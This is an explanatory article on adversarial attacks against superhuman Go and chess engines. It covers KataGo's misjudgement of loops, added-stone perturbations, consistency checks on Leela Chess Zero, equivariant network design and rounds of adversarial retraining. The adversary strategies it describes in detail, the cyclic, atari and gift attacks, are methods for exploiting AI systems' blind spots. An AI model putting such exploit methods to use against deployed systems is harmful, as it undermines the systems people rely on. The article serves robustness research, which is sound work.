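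In the 2026 Go Magic interview, Wu also discussed the corner rule, a rule for judging an eye by the four points diagonal to it, which fails on two-headed dragons. The rule suits a convolutional network because it depends only on the nine points in and around the eye, the area that one 3×3 convolution covers.

The corner rule makes a living loop look dead, so it can't by itself explain why KataGo leaves an endangered loop undefended. But the rule's failure may help explain why training doesn't correct the circulating count. If a loop lives on eyes that only look false, a network that counts too many eyes or liberties still correctly evaluates the loop as alive, so the result of the game doesn't penalize the error.

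### Cutting the loop

The LessWrong post that prompted Wu's comments, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), had argued that a faulty method for counting liberties on loops couldn't fully explain the exploit, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. The post offered no alternative explanation.

Wu replied that this was evidence for the theory. If KataGo handles interior liberties well without a large loop and fails consistently with one, then the loop is what matters. Wu had also tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged, using a pattern called a crosscut to open the loop while keeping the group inside it enclosed. This diagram shows the idea on a small scale, with X for Black, O for White, and one undecided point at f7.

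```
8   . . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . * X X .
6   . X X X X X O X .
5   . X O O O O O X .
4   . X O . O . O X .
3   . X O O O O O X .
2   . X X X X X X X .
1   . . . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g h i
```

With a black stone on the marked point, the black group runs all the way round and joins up with itself. With a white stone there, the black stones at f6 and g7 touch only diagonally, so the loop is open. Black still has a single group, because the stones connect the other way round. White's inner group is still shut in too, because the white stones at g6 and f7 also touch only diagonally. Black has 25 liberties in the first case and 24 in the second, so very little about the fight has changed. (The loops that KataGo misjudges are much larger than this one.)

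Wu illustrated one case in which the surrounding stones formed a closed loop and two in which they didn't link back to themselves. KataGo consistently misjudged positions with a closed loop and had no trouble with positions like the other two. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were on the outside or shared with the enclosed group.

This is good evidence that the loop itself triggers the failure. After the cut, the group is still large, still surrounds an enemy group and still has liberties inside, so none of these features is enough on its own to trigger it. Wu described the pattern across many positions but gave no counts, so it is unclear how often the cut fails to help.

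The test gives much less evidence about what the network does with a loop. Circulating totals would produce this result, but so would a learned rule that closed rings are safe. A network might learn that rule because, in ordinary games, a large ring of stones usually surrounds its owner's territory and is in no danger. Cutting the ring would also stop the rule from applying. To separate the two explanations, someone could keep the ring closed and vary its real liberties and eyes. A circulating count should grow with the number of liberties or eyes, while a rule about closed rings should give much the same answer each time.

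The loop doesn't always have to be complete. In some of the games that the adversary lost, the target was a loop with one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues think the network probably still treats such a group as a loop. They also show a position of this kind that KataGo misjudged. If the network passes liberty totals only between touching stones, the gap should have stopped them. The explanation still works if the network also passes totals across gaps that the opponent can't exploit, much as players treat two stones as connected when nobody can cut them apart. That would be sensible to learn, but it makes the network's method harder to determine.

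### Inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for the failure in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one without, and ran the network on each with no search.

They constructed the first pair by hand, recolouring two neighbouring stones to open the loop. This did not change the score, the liberty counts, the status of any group or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The second pair came from a human player's game against KataGo and differed in the colour of one stone. In both pairs the looping group was dead. In the third pair, which came from one of the adversary's games, the group was alive and one stone was moved by one space. As a control, they took a position where the loop was already broken and moved a stone without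 affecting the loop or the game.

At layer 25, the activations for looping and non-looping positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, not just around the loop. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the group was alive. They were not unusual in the control.

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the position fixed and varied the network, using versions of KataGo from before and after its developers began adding looping positions to its training. The two most recent versions differed from the earlier ones far more than ordinary training over a similar period would explain. The difference was small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26 the same channels stood out again, so training on loops affected them in much the same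 way as cutting the loop.

The depth fits Wu's account but doesn't favour a circulating count over the alternatives. Almost all of these layers are residual blocks with two convolutions each, so a signal can have travelled about 20 points by layer 11 and about 50 by layer 26. That is enough for signals from both sides of a large loop to meet and then complete a lap, but any other calculation that depended on the whole loop would need as many layers.

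Wang and colleagues warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, since the networks start to differ earlier. Their caution seems justified. A channel that changes at every point of the board is more likely to hold a judgement about who is winning than the liberty count of one group. The sign of these activations depends on whose turn it is, and the difference is fainter where the group is safe anyway, as we'd expect if the channels recorded the consequence of a misjudged group. Any miscount would then occur in an earlier layer.

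Interpretability research, which tries to work out the methods a network has learned, has come close to this question without answering it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* showed that such work is possible in Go. In Leela Zero, changing one channel in the first five blocks reversed about 80% of a ladder breaker's effect on the network's choice of move, and the network worked out that effect almost as soon as information from the breaker could arrive. The paper also suggested liberty counting as a good next target, because the network needs a method that works for groups of any shape. Two trainees started on this but didn't get very far.

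A strong network probably doesn't count literal liberties, which is part of the difficulty. In the same comment on eyes, Wu suggested looking for "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two empty points beside it, for example, may take three moves to capture because the opponent has to protect a stone before filling one of them. The number can also depend on which enemy group is in the race. Wu pointed to positions in which Leela Zero can't detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and took them as a sign that these networks combine many rules of thumb instead of learning one general method.

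Wu recommended starting with eyes because a group more or less either has an eye or doesn't, and a network only has to count to two. If the circulating account is right, a researcher should be able to find a channel that indicates one eye along an open chain and two when the same stones are closed into a ring.

### A bias in learning, with too few loops to correct it

Wu thought it more than 70% likely that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason for the failure, even if the details of this explanation turn out to be wrong. Wu said there was no explicit evidence or confirmation yet for the specific claim that networks settle on the recursive sum.

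Even if the details are right, this explanation concerns what a convolutional network tends to learn, not what it can represent. Wu argues that a correct method for judging loops would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that training would almost never reward it. Wu noted that even in top professional play, a notable case of a large loop in danger occurs only every few years, and commentators treat it as news.

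Wu had already seen that kind of trade-off in 2018. *GoNN*, Wu's notes under the name lightvector, reports that the first version of the group-wide layer, which takes a maximum over connected stones, improved the network's judgement of large groups but made it slightly worse at predicting moves overall. Training that rewards average accuracy would do little to favour such a layer.

The choice of a maximum also matters here because repetition around a loop doesn't change it. The largest of 3, 1 and 2 is 3 however many times each number appears. A maximum can carry to every stone the information that its group has an eye somewhere, but not how many eyes the group has. Dilated convolutions, Wu's other remedy from that time, would not stop totals from being counted repeatedly around a loop, because they would only make the totals travel faster.

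Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion described what would happen if a network truly could not represent loops. Further training against an attacker who builds loops in the top left corner could teach it to treat that corner as dangerous. The attacker would then move to another corner, the network would learn to treat that one as dangerous and forget the first, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. Wu's account is more hopeful, because it implies that enough varied examples would lead training to favor the better method. When Wu wrote, KataGo had been training for two months with a small share of looping positions in its data, and its predictions had already shifted dramatically in many of them.

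If Wu is right, scarce data can't be the whole explanation either, because self-play is full of capturing races between large groups. A player who understood those would need only one extra idea to handle a loop. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post about attempts to defend Go programs, Wu described the tricky part as a failure to generalise from ordinary races to races that involve loops. This claim is broader than the one from 2023 and doesn't depend on anything circulating. It also allows for many separate errors, since loops differ in size, type of eye and whether the group inside is alive. By the time of the Go Magic interview, Wu thought nobody was entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake.

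Wu found the same misjudgement in MiniGo, another open reproduction of AlphaZero, but MiniGo also uses convolution, so the finding does not show how much convolution in particular is to blame. Passing messages between neighbours could plausibly lead a network to this error, but other designs might make the same error for different reasons. Wu did not know in 2023 whether a transformer would do any better.

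## Equivalent positions judged differently: added stones and mirrored boards, 2022 to 2026

Wang and colleagues compared nearly identical boards with and without a loop, and the same method works for other errors. Two positions are semantically equivalent if they look different but deserve the same judgement. A program that judges them differently must be wrong about at least one. The tester doesn't need to know which, so the method is useful for checking programs that play better than anyone who might test them.

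### Adding a stone that does nothing

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a network misidentify what the picture contains. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* Every change to a Go board is visible, so they looked for changes that don't matter to the game.

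Their one-stone attack takes a position from a real game and adds a stone for one player while the other passes. The two-stone attack adds one stone of each colour. Neither attack changes whose turn it is. The new stones must be in areas that already belong securely to one side, where an extra stone usually wastes a turn.

A second program, the examiner, checks whether an added stone is meaningless. Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network as the examiner, with 800 simulations per position (roughly the same as visits). An altered position counts as equivalent if the examiner's estimate of the winning chances changes by at most 10 percentage points, and in the two-stone attack each stone must also pass this test alone. Since the new stones could distort the examiner's estimate too, it also evaluates the altered board after the move it rated best on the original one, and keeps the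 more favourable estimate.

The attack can target either of the network's outputs. A value attack succeeds if the program's estimate was within 15 points of the examiner's on the original board but is at least 50 points off on the altered one. A policy attack succeeds if the program chose a sound move before and now chooses one that loses at least 50 points, according to the examiner. The original move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must be bad on both boards. A human can then compare the two moves.

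In one example, KataGo plays Black with 50 simulations and correctly chooses E1, which kills a large white group. After the attack adds stones at B19 and P1, KataGo plays E11 instead. This saves four black stones but gives up the much bigger capture, a mistake an amateur can see.

An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, far too many to examine at 800 simulations each. Lan and colleagues therefore search backwards from the end of the game. A stone that matters late in the game would usually have mattered earlier too, when less of the board was settled, so the search can skip it from then on. They also use the target program's own quick verdict as a filter. Write v for the target's estimate, V for the examiner's, s for the original board and s′ for the altered one. In a successful value attack, v(s′) and V(s′) differ by at least 0.5, while V(s′) and V(s) differ by at most 0.1.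 Therefore

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already computed V(s), so checking this takes only one evaluation by the target. The check removes more than 99% of the candidates, and the whole search is usually over 100 times faster than trying everything.

### How often the attack succeeds

Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, a Go program from Taiwan, on 99 games by strong programs and top human players. An attack succeeds if it finds at least one failing position in a game. These are the success rates against the networks without tree search.

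| Program | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

A rate of 100% means only that every game contains at least one failure among hundreds of thousands of candidates, and it would be surprising if a network had none. The number of evaluations needed to find a failure is more informative. To find a wrong estimate, the search needed on average about 40 evaluations of CGI's network, 6,000 of KataGo's, 11,000 of ELF OpenGo's and 38,000 of Leela Zero's. KataGo was by far the strongest player of the four, yet errors in its estimates were easier to find than errors in ELF OpenGo's or Leela Zero's. Errors in its choice of moves were the hardest to find, taking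 about 128,000 evaluations, compared with roughly 17,000 for each of the other programs.

Lan and colleagues then gave KataGo some search, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
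| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, two added stones make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of games at 50 simulations. The detailed results, however, give 58% (11 games) as the rate of wrong estimates and 68% (13 games) as the rate of losing moves. The difference is only two games, and with a sample this small the true rate of losing moves could be from about 45% to 85%.

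A little search made the one-stone attack on KataGo's moves more successful. If the policy gives the right move almost no probability, a search of only a few simulations will never reach it. Going from 25 to 50 simulations, the highest number with a published rate, cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 21%. Lan and colleagues point out that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, was superhuman at 50 simulations, but KataGo seems to need a few hundred. The trend suggests that many of these failures would disappear under ordinary playing conditions, whereas the cyclic attack still works at millions of visits.

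Positions from one-sided games were harder to attack, probably because an obvious winner is hard to misjudge. In positions from 20 games that KataGo's 40-block network had played against a much weaker opponent, the one-stone attack produced no losing moves.

The errors also occur in NoGo, a related game that forbids capturing, so they are not specific to Go's captures. Lan and colleagues found bad moves in half of 20 self-play games on a 9×9 board. An older type of search program could identify these moves as bad, even though it had lost all 1,000 games against the attacked program.

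### Misled by the last move

Many of the policy attacks worked because the networks rely too heavily on the most recent move. These networks receive the recent history of the game as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones are the latest entries in that history. Strong players rarely waste a move, so in training the last move nearly always matters and the best reply is often close to it. Relying on the last move therefore works very well in normal play but can fail when a player adds a pointless stone.

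The E1 example is good evidence for this explanation. KataGo's network finds E1 even without search if the input lists an earlier white move at E3 as the latest one. The stones on the board are the same in both cases, so the network can represent the right answer for that board, but the recorded history causes it to miss that answer. This is very direct evidence against a representation limit, though it covers only one position.

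Lan and colleagues used the finding to build a partial defence. They ran the network twice, once with the true order of moves and once with an earlier pair of moves listed last, and averaged the two policies. When the network played without search, the attack's success rate at causing losing moves fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The misleading order still contributes half of the average, so the experiment probably understates how many failures come from the move history.

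This pattern fits both a learning bias, because the rule about the last move is simple, and a data gap, because few training games would correct it. All four programs are convolutional, so their shared failure again can't show whether convolution in particular is responsible.

### When the examiner is wrong

The examiner is a version of KataGo, so it may well share blind spots with the programs it checks. Shared blind spots tend to make the value attack miss failures rather than report false ones. If the examiner and the target misjudge the altered board in the same way, as is likely with loops, their evaluations match and the search records nothing.

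The search would report a false failure only if an added stone mattered, the examiner failed to detect this, and the target detected it with less search. This should be rare. In a policy attack, however, the examiner also determines which moves are losing, and it can be wrong about that even if the added stones are meaningless.

Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other 10 after discussion. They confirmed every losing move the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because even a short search avoids the most obvious blunders and leaves subtler ones. Much of the 68% figure may therefore depend on the examiner's judgment alone.

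An exact solver could sometimes replace the examiner. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) use relevance zones, the parts of the board that matter to whether a group lives. If a proof that a group lives uses only the points inside such a zone, a stone added outside it cannot change the result. This guarantee would not depend on any network's evaluation, but it would cover only the fate of that group, not who is winning the game.

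### Rotated and colour-swapped chess positions

In chess, some equivalences follow from the rules, so no examiner is necessary. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, on four of them:

- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, should leave the evaluation unchanged for the player to move.
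- Rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing if there are no pawns and no castling, because the other rules don't depend on direction.
- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- The evaluation should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move, since it is supposed to assume best play already.

Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When it searched 400 positions per evaluation, its scores differed by more than the stated amount in these shares of cases.

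| Equivalence | Cases | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences are small (a gap of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of expected score), but a few are very large. In the examples that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points. They also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the worst cases to produce worse ones. At 1,600 positions per evaluation, the algorithm found the largest failures up to nine times as often as random sampling.

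The gap between colour swaps and rotations probably comes from Leela's design. Like AlphaZero, it presents the board to its network from the side of the player to move, so swapping the colours gives the network almost the same input. It has no equivalent for rotation. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable. The colour-swap test used positions from master games, while the rotation test used random eight-piece positions without pawns and scored each one by the largest difference over several orientations. Such positions rarely occur in real play, so a gap in the training data could explain part of the result.

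More search reduced these failures, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues found that, for recommended moves, evaluations made without search differed by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 3.2%. With 3,200 positions searched per evaluation, those shares fell to 6.5% and under 0.01%. Between 400 and 3,200 positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference, so each doubling of search removed roughly a third to a half of the remaining failures.

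Some of these inconsistencies arise without a neural network. Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, could at that time evaluate positions with either a small network or a handwritten formula. Fluri and colleagues had both versions search 81,000 positions. The scores for a board and its rotated or reflected version differed by more than 0.05 in 25.9% of cases with the formula, compared with 7.5% with the network.

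In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) traced most of Stockfish's inconsistent evaluations of equivalent positions to its search. They repeated an earlier study that had found many mismatches when Stockfish looked 10 half-moves ahead. Looking 20 ahead didn't reliably reduce them on the original mix of random boards, puzzles and real games. But on 21,000 positions from real games, the mismatch rate for one of the symmetries averaged only 3.4%. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the mismatches always disappeared once Stockfish searched deeply enough.

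The main cause was the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, so the search examines different lines and can reach a different score. Martin and colleagues forced the same order on both boards and found that this explained most of the differences. They consider it a normal property of the search, not a bug. A mismatch in a complete engine may therefore have nothing to do with its network.

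More recently, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to evaluate chess positions written out as text, before and after a half-turn of the board. Each model's two scores were within three pawns of each other on at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. But the models often misread the board. They declined to score a rotated position 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of those cases they wrongly called it illegal, often because they misread one side as having two kings. These results have little bearing on networks that receive the board directly. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the rotation test on Leela's newer transformer networks, or of the added-stone test on current versions of KataGo.

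### Building the symmetry in

A Go board has eight symmetries, which are its four rotations and the mirror image of each. If turning the board leaves a network's value unchanged, the network is invariant. Its policy should instead turn with the board, so that the best move in one corner becomes the best move in another. This property is called equivariance. Carroll and Beel (2020), in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, write it as

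N(gx) = g′N(x)

where x is the board, N the network, g a rotation or reflection of the board, and g′ the matching change to the moves. In Go, g and g′ are the same operation. In chess, AlphaZero's output describes moves by compass direction, so reflecting the board must also exchange north-east with north-west.

Any network can gain this property if the program evaluates all eight versions of the board, turns each policy back to the original orientation, and averages the results. Suppose a network gives Black these winning chances on two boards. On board A, the fight is close. On board B, both Black's large looping group and the game are already lost.

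| Orientation | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| As played | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Turned 90° | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Turned 180° | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Turned 270° | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Mirrored | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Mirrored, turned 90° | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Mirrored, turned 180° | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Mirrored, turned 270° | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| **Average** | **0.57** | **0.98** |

The program averages the same eight numbers whichever version of board A it starts from, so it always gets 0.57. The stray 0.30 lowers the average only slightly. On board B the average is just as consistent, but it is completely wrong because the network makes the same mistake in every orientation.

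Averaging takes eight evaluations per position. Picking a random orientation for each position in the search takes only one, and the errors partly cancel over many positions. AlphaGo Zero did this and also trained on all eight versions of each position, while AlphaZero dropped both so that the same method would also work for chess and shogi. In the forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a commenter defended leaving symmetry out of Leela Zero's network. The commenter argued that networks learn better from a random start, and that with random orientations in self-play, whatever the network learns in one orientation soon carries over to the others. That is plausible, but the commenter gave no measurements.

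Designers can also build the symmetry into the layers. For example, a filter might give a stone above a point a weight of 2, below it 1, to the left 0 and to the right 1. A lone stone above the point produces 2, and turning the board by 180° changes this to 1. Averaging the output over the eight orientations gives (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1 for a stone on any side. A filter with a weight of 1 on every side would give that result directly. But a network made only of such filters could not detect direction anywhere in its layers, which would make it much less capable.

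Carroll and Beel avoid this by running each layer on every transformed version of its input, keeping the results side by side, and adding them together only at the end. The layers can still detect direction, but the network as a whole is exactly equivariant. The method works for any type of layer and for networks with skip connections, and it improved their networks' play at checkers. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) extends the idea to a complete agent and proves that the agent's moves turn with the board if all of its networks are equivariant.

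Averaging over rotations removes failures under rotation from any network, so these failures come from a design choice, not from a general limit on what neural networks can represent. A designer may reasonably decide to use the extra computation for a larger network or more search instead.

A network can be built to treat a board's eight symmetries alike because they are the same for every position, but no such construction exists for meaningless stones. Whether a stone matters depends on everything around it. A ladder breaker can decide the game, but the same stone may do nothing once the ladder is gone. A network would therefore have to understand the position before it could know which stones to ignore. Neither convolution nor attention provides that understanding in advance, so the program has to get it from training or search. Lan and colleagues suggest training on the failures their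 attack finds.

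## Training on the failing positions, 2022 to 2026

If KataGo misjudged loops only because its training games contained too few of them, training on more loops should fix the problem. David Wu began trying this in December 2022. Researchers then repeatedly attacked the retrained networks, and their results show how much the extra training helped and what it failed to fix.

### Starting self-play games from loops

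Ordinary games contained too few loops for training, but the cyclic adversary produced plenty. Wu, writing as lightvector, described a very early experiment that would use the adversary to generate many semi-random examples and add a tiny share of them to KataGo's training. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games, about one in 1,250, from handwritten positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo then played both sides as usual. Go players online later found other kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

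Self-play tends to leave looped groups alone, and starting games with a loop already on the board gets around this. If a game starts close enough to the capture, the search can find it, and the result then contradicts the network's evaluation.

When the retraining started, it wasn't clear that it would work. A commenter in the Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* compared it with image recognition, where a network trained on altered pictures learns to resist those exact alterations but still fails on slightly different ones. The commenter was more hopeful about Go because each weakness found so far matched a clear concept, such as passing too early or looping groups. Perhaps the network could learn these concepts one at a time until no obvious ones remained. It wouldn't have to judge every loop correctly, since search could correct the remaining errors once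 its judgments were roughly right.

The early results supported this view. After two months, Wu reported in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's predictions on loops were still improving with each new network and showed no sign of levelling off. Some kinds of loop were harder to learn, however. Wu inferred that loops had previously appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of the training games.

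By May 2023 the original attack had stopped working. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' project website, reports that the new KataGo network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without search. The 2022 network had lost every such game. Both networks were convolutional, so a convolutional network can defend against this attack.

### New attacks on the retrained networks

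The researchers then fine-tuned their adversary, meaning they continued training it, against the retrained KataGo. They did this for three KataGo networks in turn. The share of compute in the table is the total compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversary it started from, divided by the total used to train the corresponding KataGo network.

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's share of compute | Adversary's wins |
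|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 13% | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

All three adversaries captured loops. The one from May 2023 built them at the centre of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

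The December 2023 network had a newer convolutional design and a full year of training on loops. Its adversary almost always used the same shape for the group inside the loop. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which forced the adversary into a narrower strategy.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and KataGo had improved faster than it did against the original attack. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong loop. It won more than half its games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

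The new attacks also took less compute than it appears from the table, because each adversary started from one that could already attack loops. Based on the totals that Tseng and colleagues give, the fine-tuning alone took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by an Nvidia V100 chip). That is roughly 4.5%, 3.3% and 0.7% of the compute used to train the KataGo networks under attack. Tseng and colleagues think the December adversary learned slowly because it faced a long series of gradually changing opponents and happened to settle on a strategy that was hard to improve. They therefore don't take the last attack's lower compute as a sign that the May 2024 network was easier to exploit.

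People could still win too. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes how the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, copied two of these attacks without computer help. Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the December adversary's strategy before beating the December network at 512 visits. Pelrine had to make another move seem more urgent when the network had its last chance to save the loop, and did this by threatening to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the loop. The larger loop was much easier, and Pelrine used it to beat the same network on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

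Retraining did help. None of the later adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and their win rates fell much faster as KataGo searched more. But KataGo lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits to an opponent that plays ordinary Go badly, so it still has a serious problem with loops.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining used few loops, and Wu chose them by hand. Tseng and colleagues tried a more aggressive method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained until it was beating the current adversary and had stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new victim, and the two repeated this nine times.

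During its half of a round, the victim played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength. The self-play only partly worked, and the final victim lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it started from, with both at 4,096 visits.

At 256 visits per move, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. The victims rarely reached 100%, though, and they still lost often with very little search. In the last round, for example, the victim's win rate against its training opponent stayed at about 97% with 300 visits, while its win rate with 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The network itself was evidently still improving after search was already compensating for most of its mistakes.

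The final victim could beat all the earlier adversaries. The ninth adversary, which the victim had never trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

All nine adversaries attacked loops, but in different ways. The first led the victim to build a loop with an eye, around a small living group. The second put a very large group inside the loop. The fourth to sixth changed the order of play, first claiming territory and then letting the victim invade it and close the loop from there. The seventh and eighth used ko, a situation in which players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. The ninth made a small diamond, which the victim surrounded with a square.

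The victims learned to stop one version of the attack and then lost to the next, though a person would find these attacks about equally easy to stop. To stop the ninth, for example, a player only has to capture the small group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop.

### The atari attack

An adversary that develops alongside the victim might keep using the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against the final victim, starting from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet attack loops. The new adversary had no access to the victims from earlier rounds, but it still learned to attack loops.

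This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, with only one liberty left, so KataGo could capture them on its next move. It leads KataGo to build a long loop held together partly by bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap, and if the opponent plays at one of the two points between them, the owner can connect at the other. KataGo connects, which is usually the right response, but here it uses up one of the loop's last liberties and lets the adversary capture the whole loop. KataGo could have saved the loop by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

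The atari adversary, trained with about 5% as much compute as the final victim, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second new adversary, which opens by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. So the nine rounds did make the victim harder to attack when it searches more, at least for an attacker starting afresh.

It is difficult to say how much harder, because an adversary can improve suddenly. In a discussion of the original attack, Gleave and colleagues recalled that they had considered cancelling the training run that produced it, but let it continue because some chips were idle. Within a few days the adversary began to win. The two newer adversaries had stopped improving when Tseng and colleagues ended their training, but they might have improved again with more. The ninth adversary had already beaten the same victim at 65,536 visits,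 although it had trained only against victims using up to 512.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against the December 2023 KataGo from the same early starting point, and it exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which that network becomes superhuman, and used 6% as much training compute.

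The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that prevents endless captures and recaptures by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position. In the small example below, X is Black (the adversary), O is White (KataGo), and row 1 is on the edge of the board. The outer white stones all belong to safe groups.

```
6   O O . . .
5   X X O . .
4   . X O . .
3   . X O . .
2   X X O . .
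1   . O . O .
    a b c d e
```

Black has one eye, at a3 and a4, and the group is dead. If Black plays a1, White connects at c1 and Black can't make a second eye. White therefore doesn't need to play here.

The "gift" is a white stone at a1. The two stones at a1 and b1 now share one liberty, at c1, and Black captures both by playing there. White can't respond by playing b1 to capture the stone at c1, because that would recreate the board from just before the gift, which superko forbids. White has to play somewhere else, and Black then plays b1, which gives the group a second eye at a1 and keeps it alive.

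White can escape the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that Black must answer, because the board has then changed. When Pelrine copied the attack, he therefore played very solidly to leave KataGo with few threats. He won only against KataGo without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift.

In one of the adversary's games at 512 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when this was still harmless. At moves 344 and 366 it made the same offer where the status of a dead group depended on it, and both groups came back to life. KataGo gained nothing from these offers and would have gained nothing even without the superko rule.

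Wu found that the network's predictions in such positions stay the same whichever superko rule is in force, so it hasn't learned that the rule matters there. Wu thinks this is because the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and because the same shape often appears in real games where it is harmless, the stones having been played in a different order. In the diagram, if White already had a stone at a1 and then added the one at b1, White could legally retake at b1 after Black's capture, since the resulting board would never have occurred before. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from these harmless cases.

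Nothing about this failure suggests that the network's design caused it. The shape covers only a few neighbouring points, so a couple of convolutional layers can take in all of it. The input includes the rules in force and the recent moves, so the necessary information is available. KataGo also receives a mark on every point where superko currently forbids a move, but here the ban begins only after Black's capture, too late to help the network avoid the gift. A transformer trained on the same games would have the same information and the same misleading evidence, though it might happen to learn the exception sooner.

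After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, which also suggests that the weakness came from the training data. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it much more easily than it fixes misjudged loops. Older KataGo networks did better against this adversary, but Wu found that they misjudge the same positions. The adversary had probably specialised in steering the December network into them.

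### Does the network forget old defences?

The forgetting argument, from the 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, holds that a convolutional network unable to represent loops would lose each defence while learning the next. It couldn't stop building loops altogether, because nobody can win at Go that way. A commenter in the discussion of the work by Gleave and colleagues compared this to squeezing a balloon, where pressing one side only makes another bulge.

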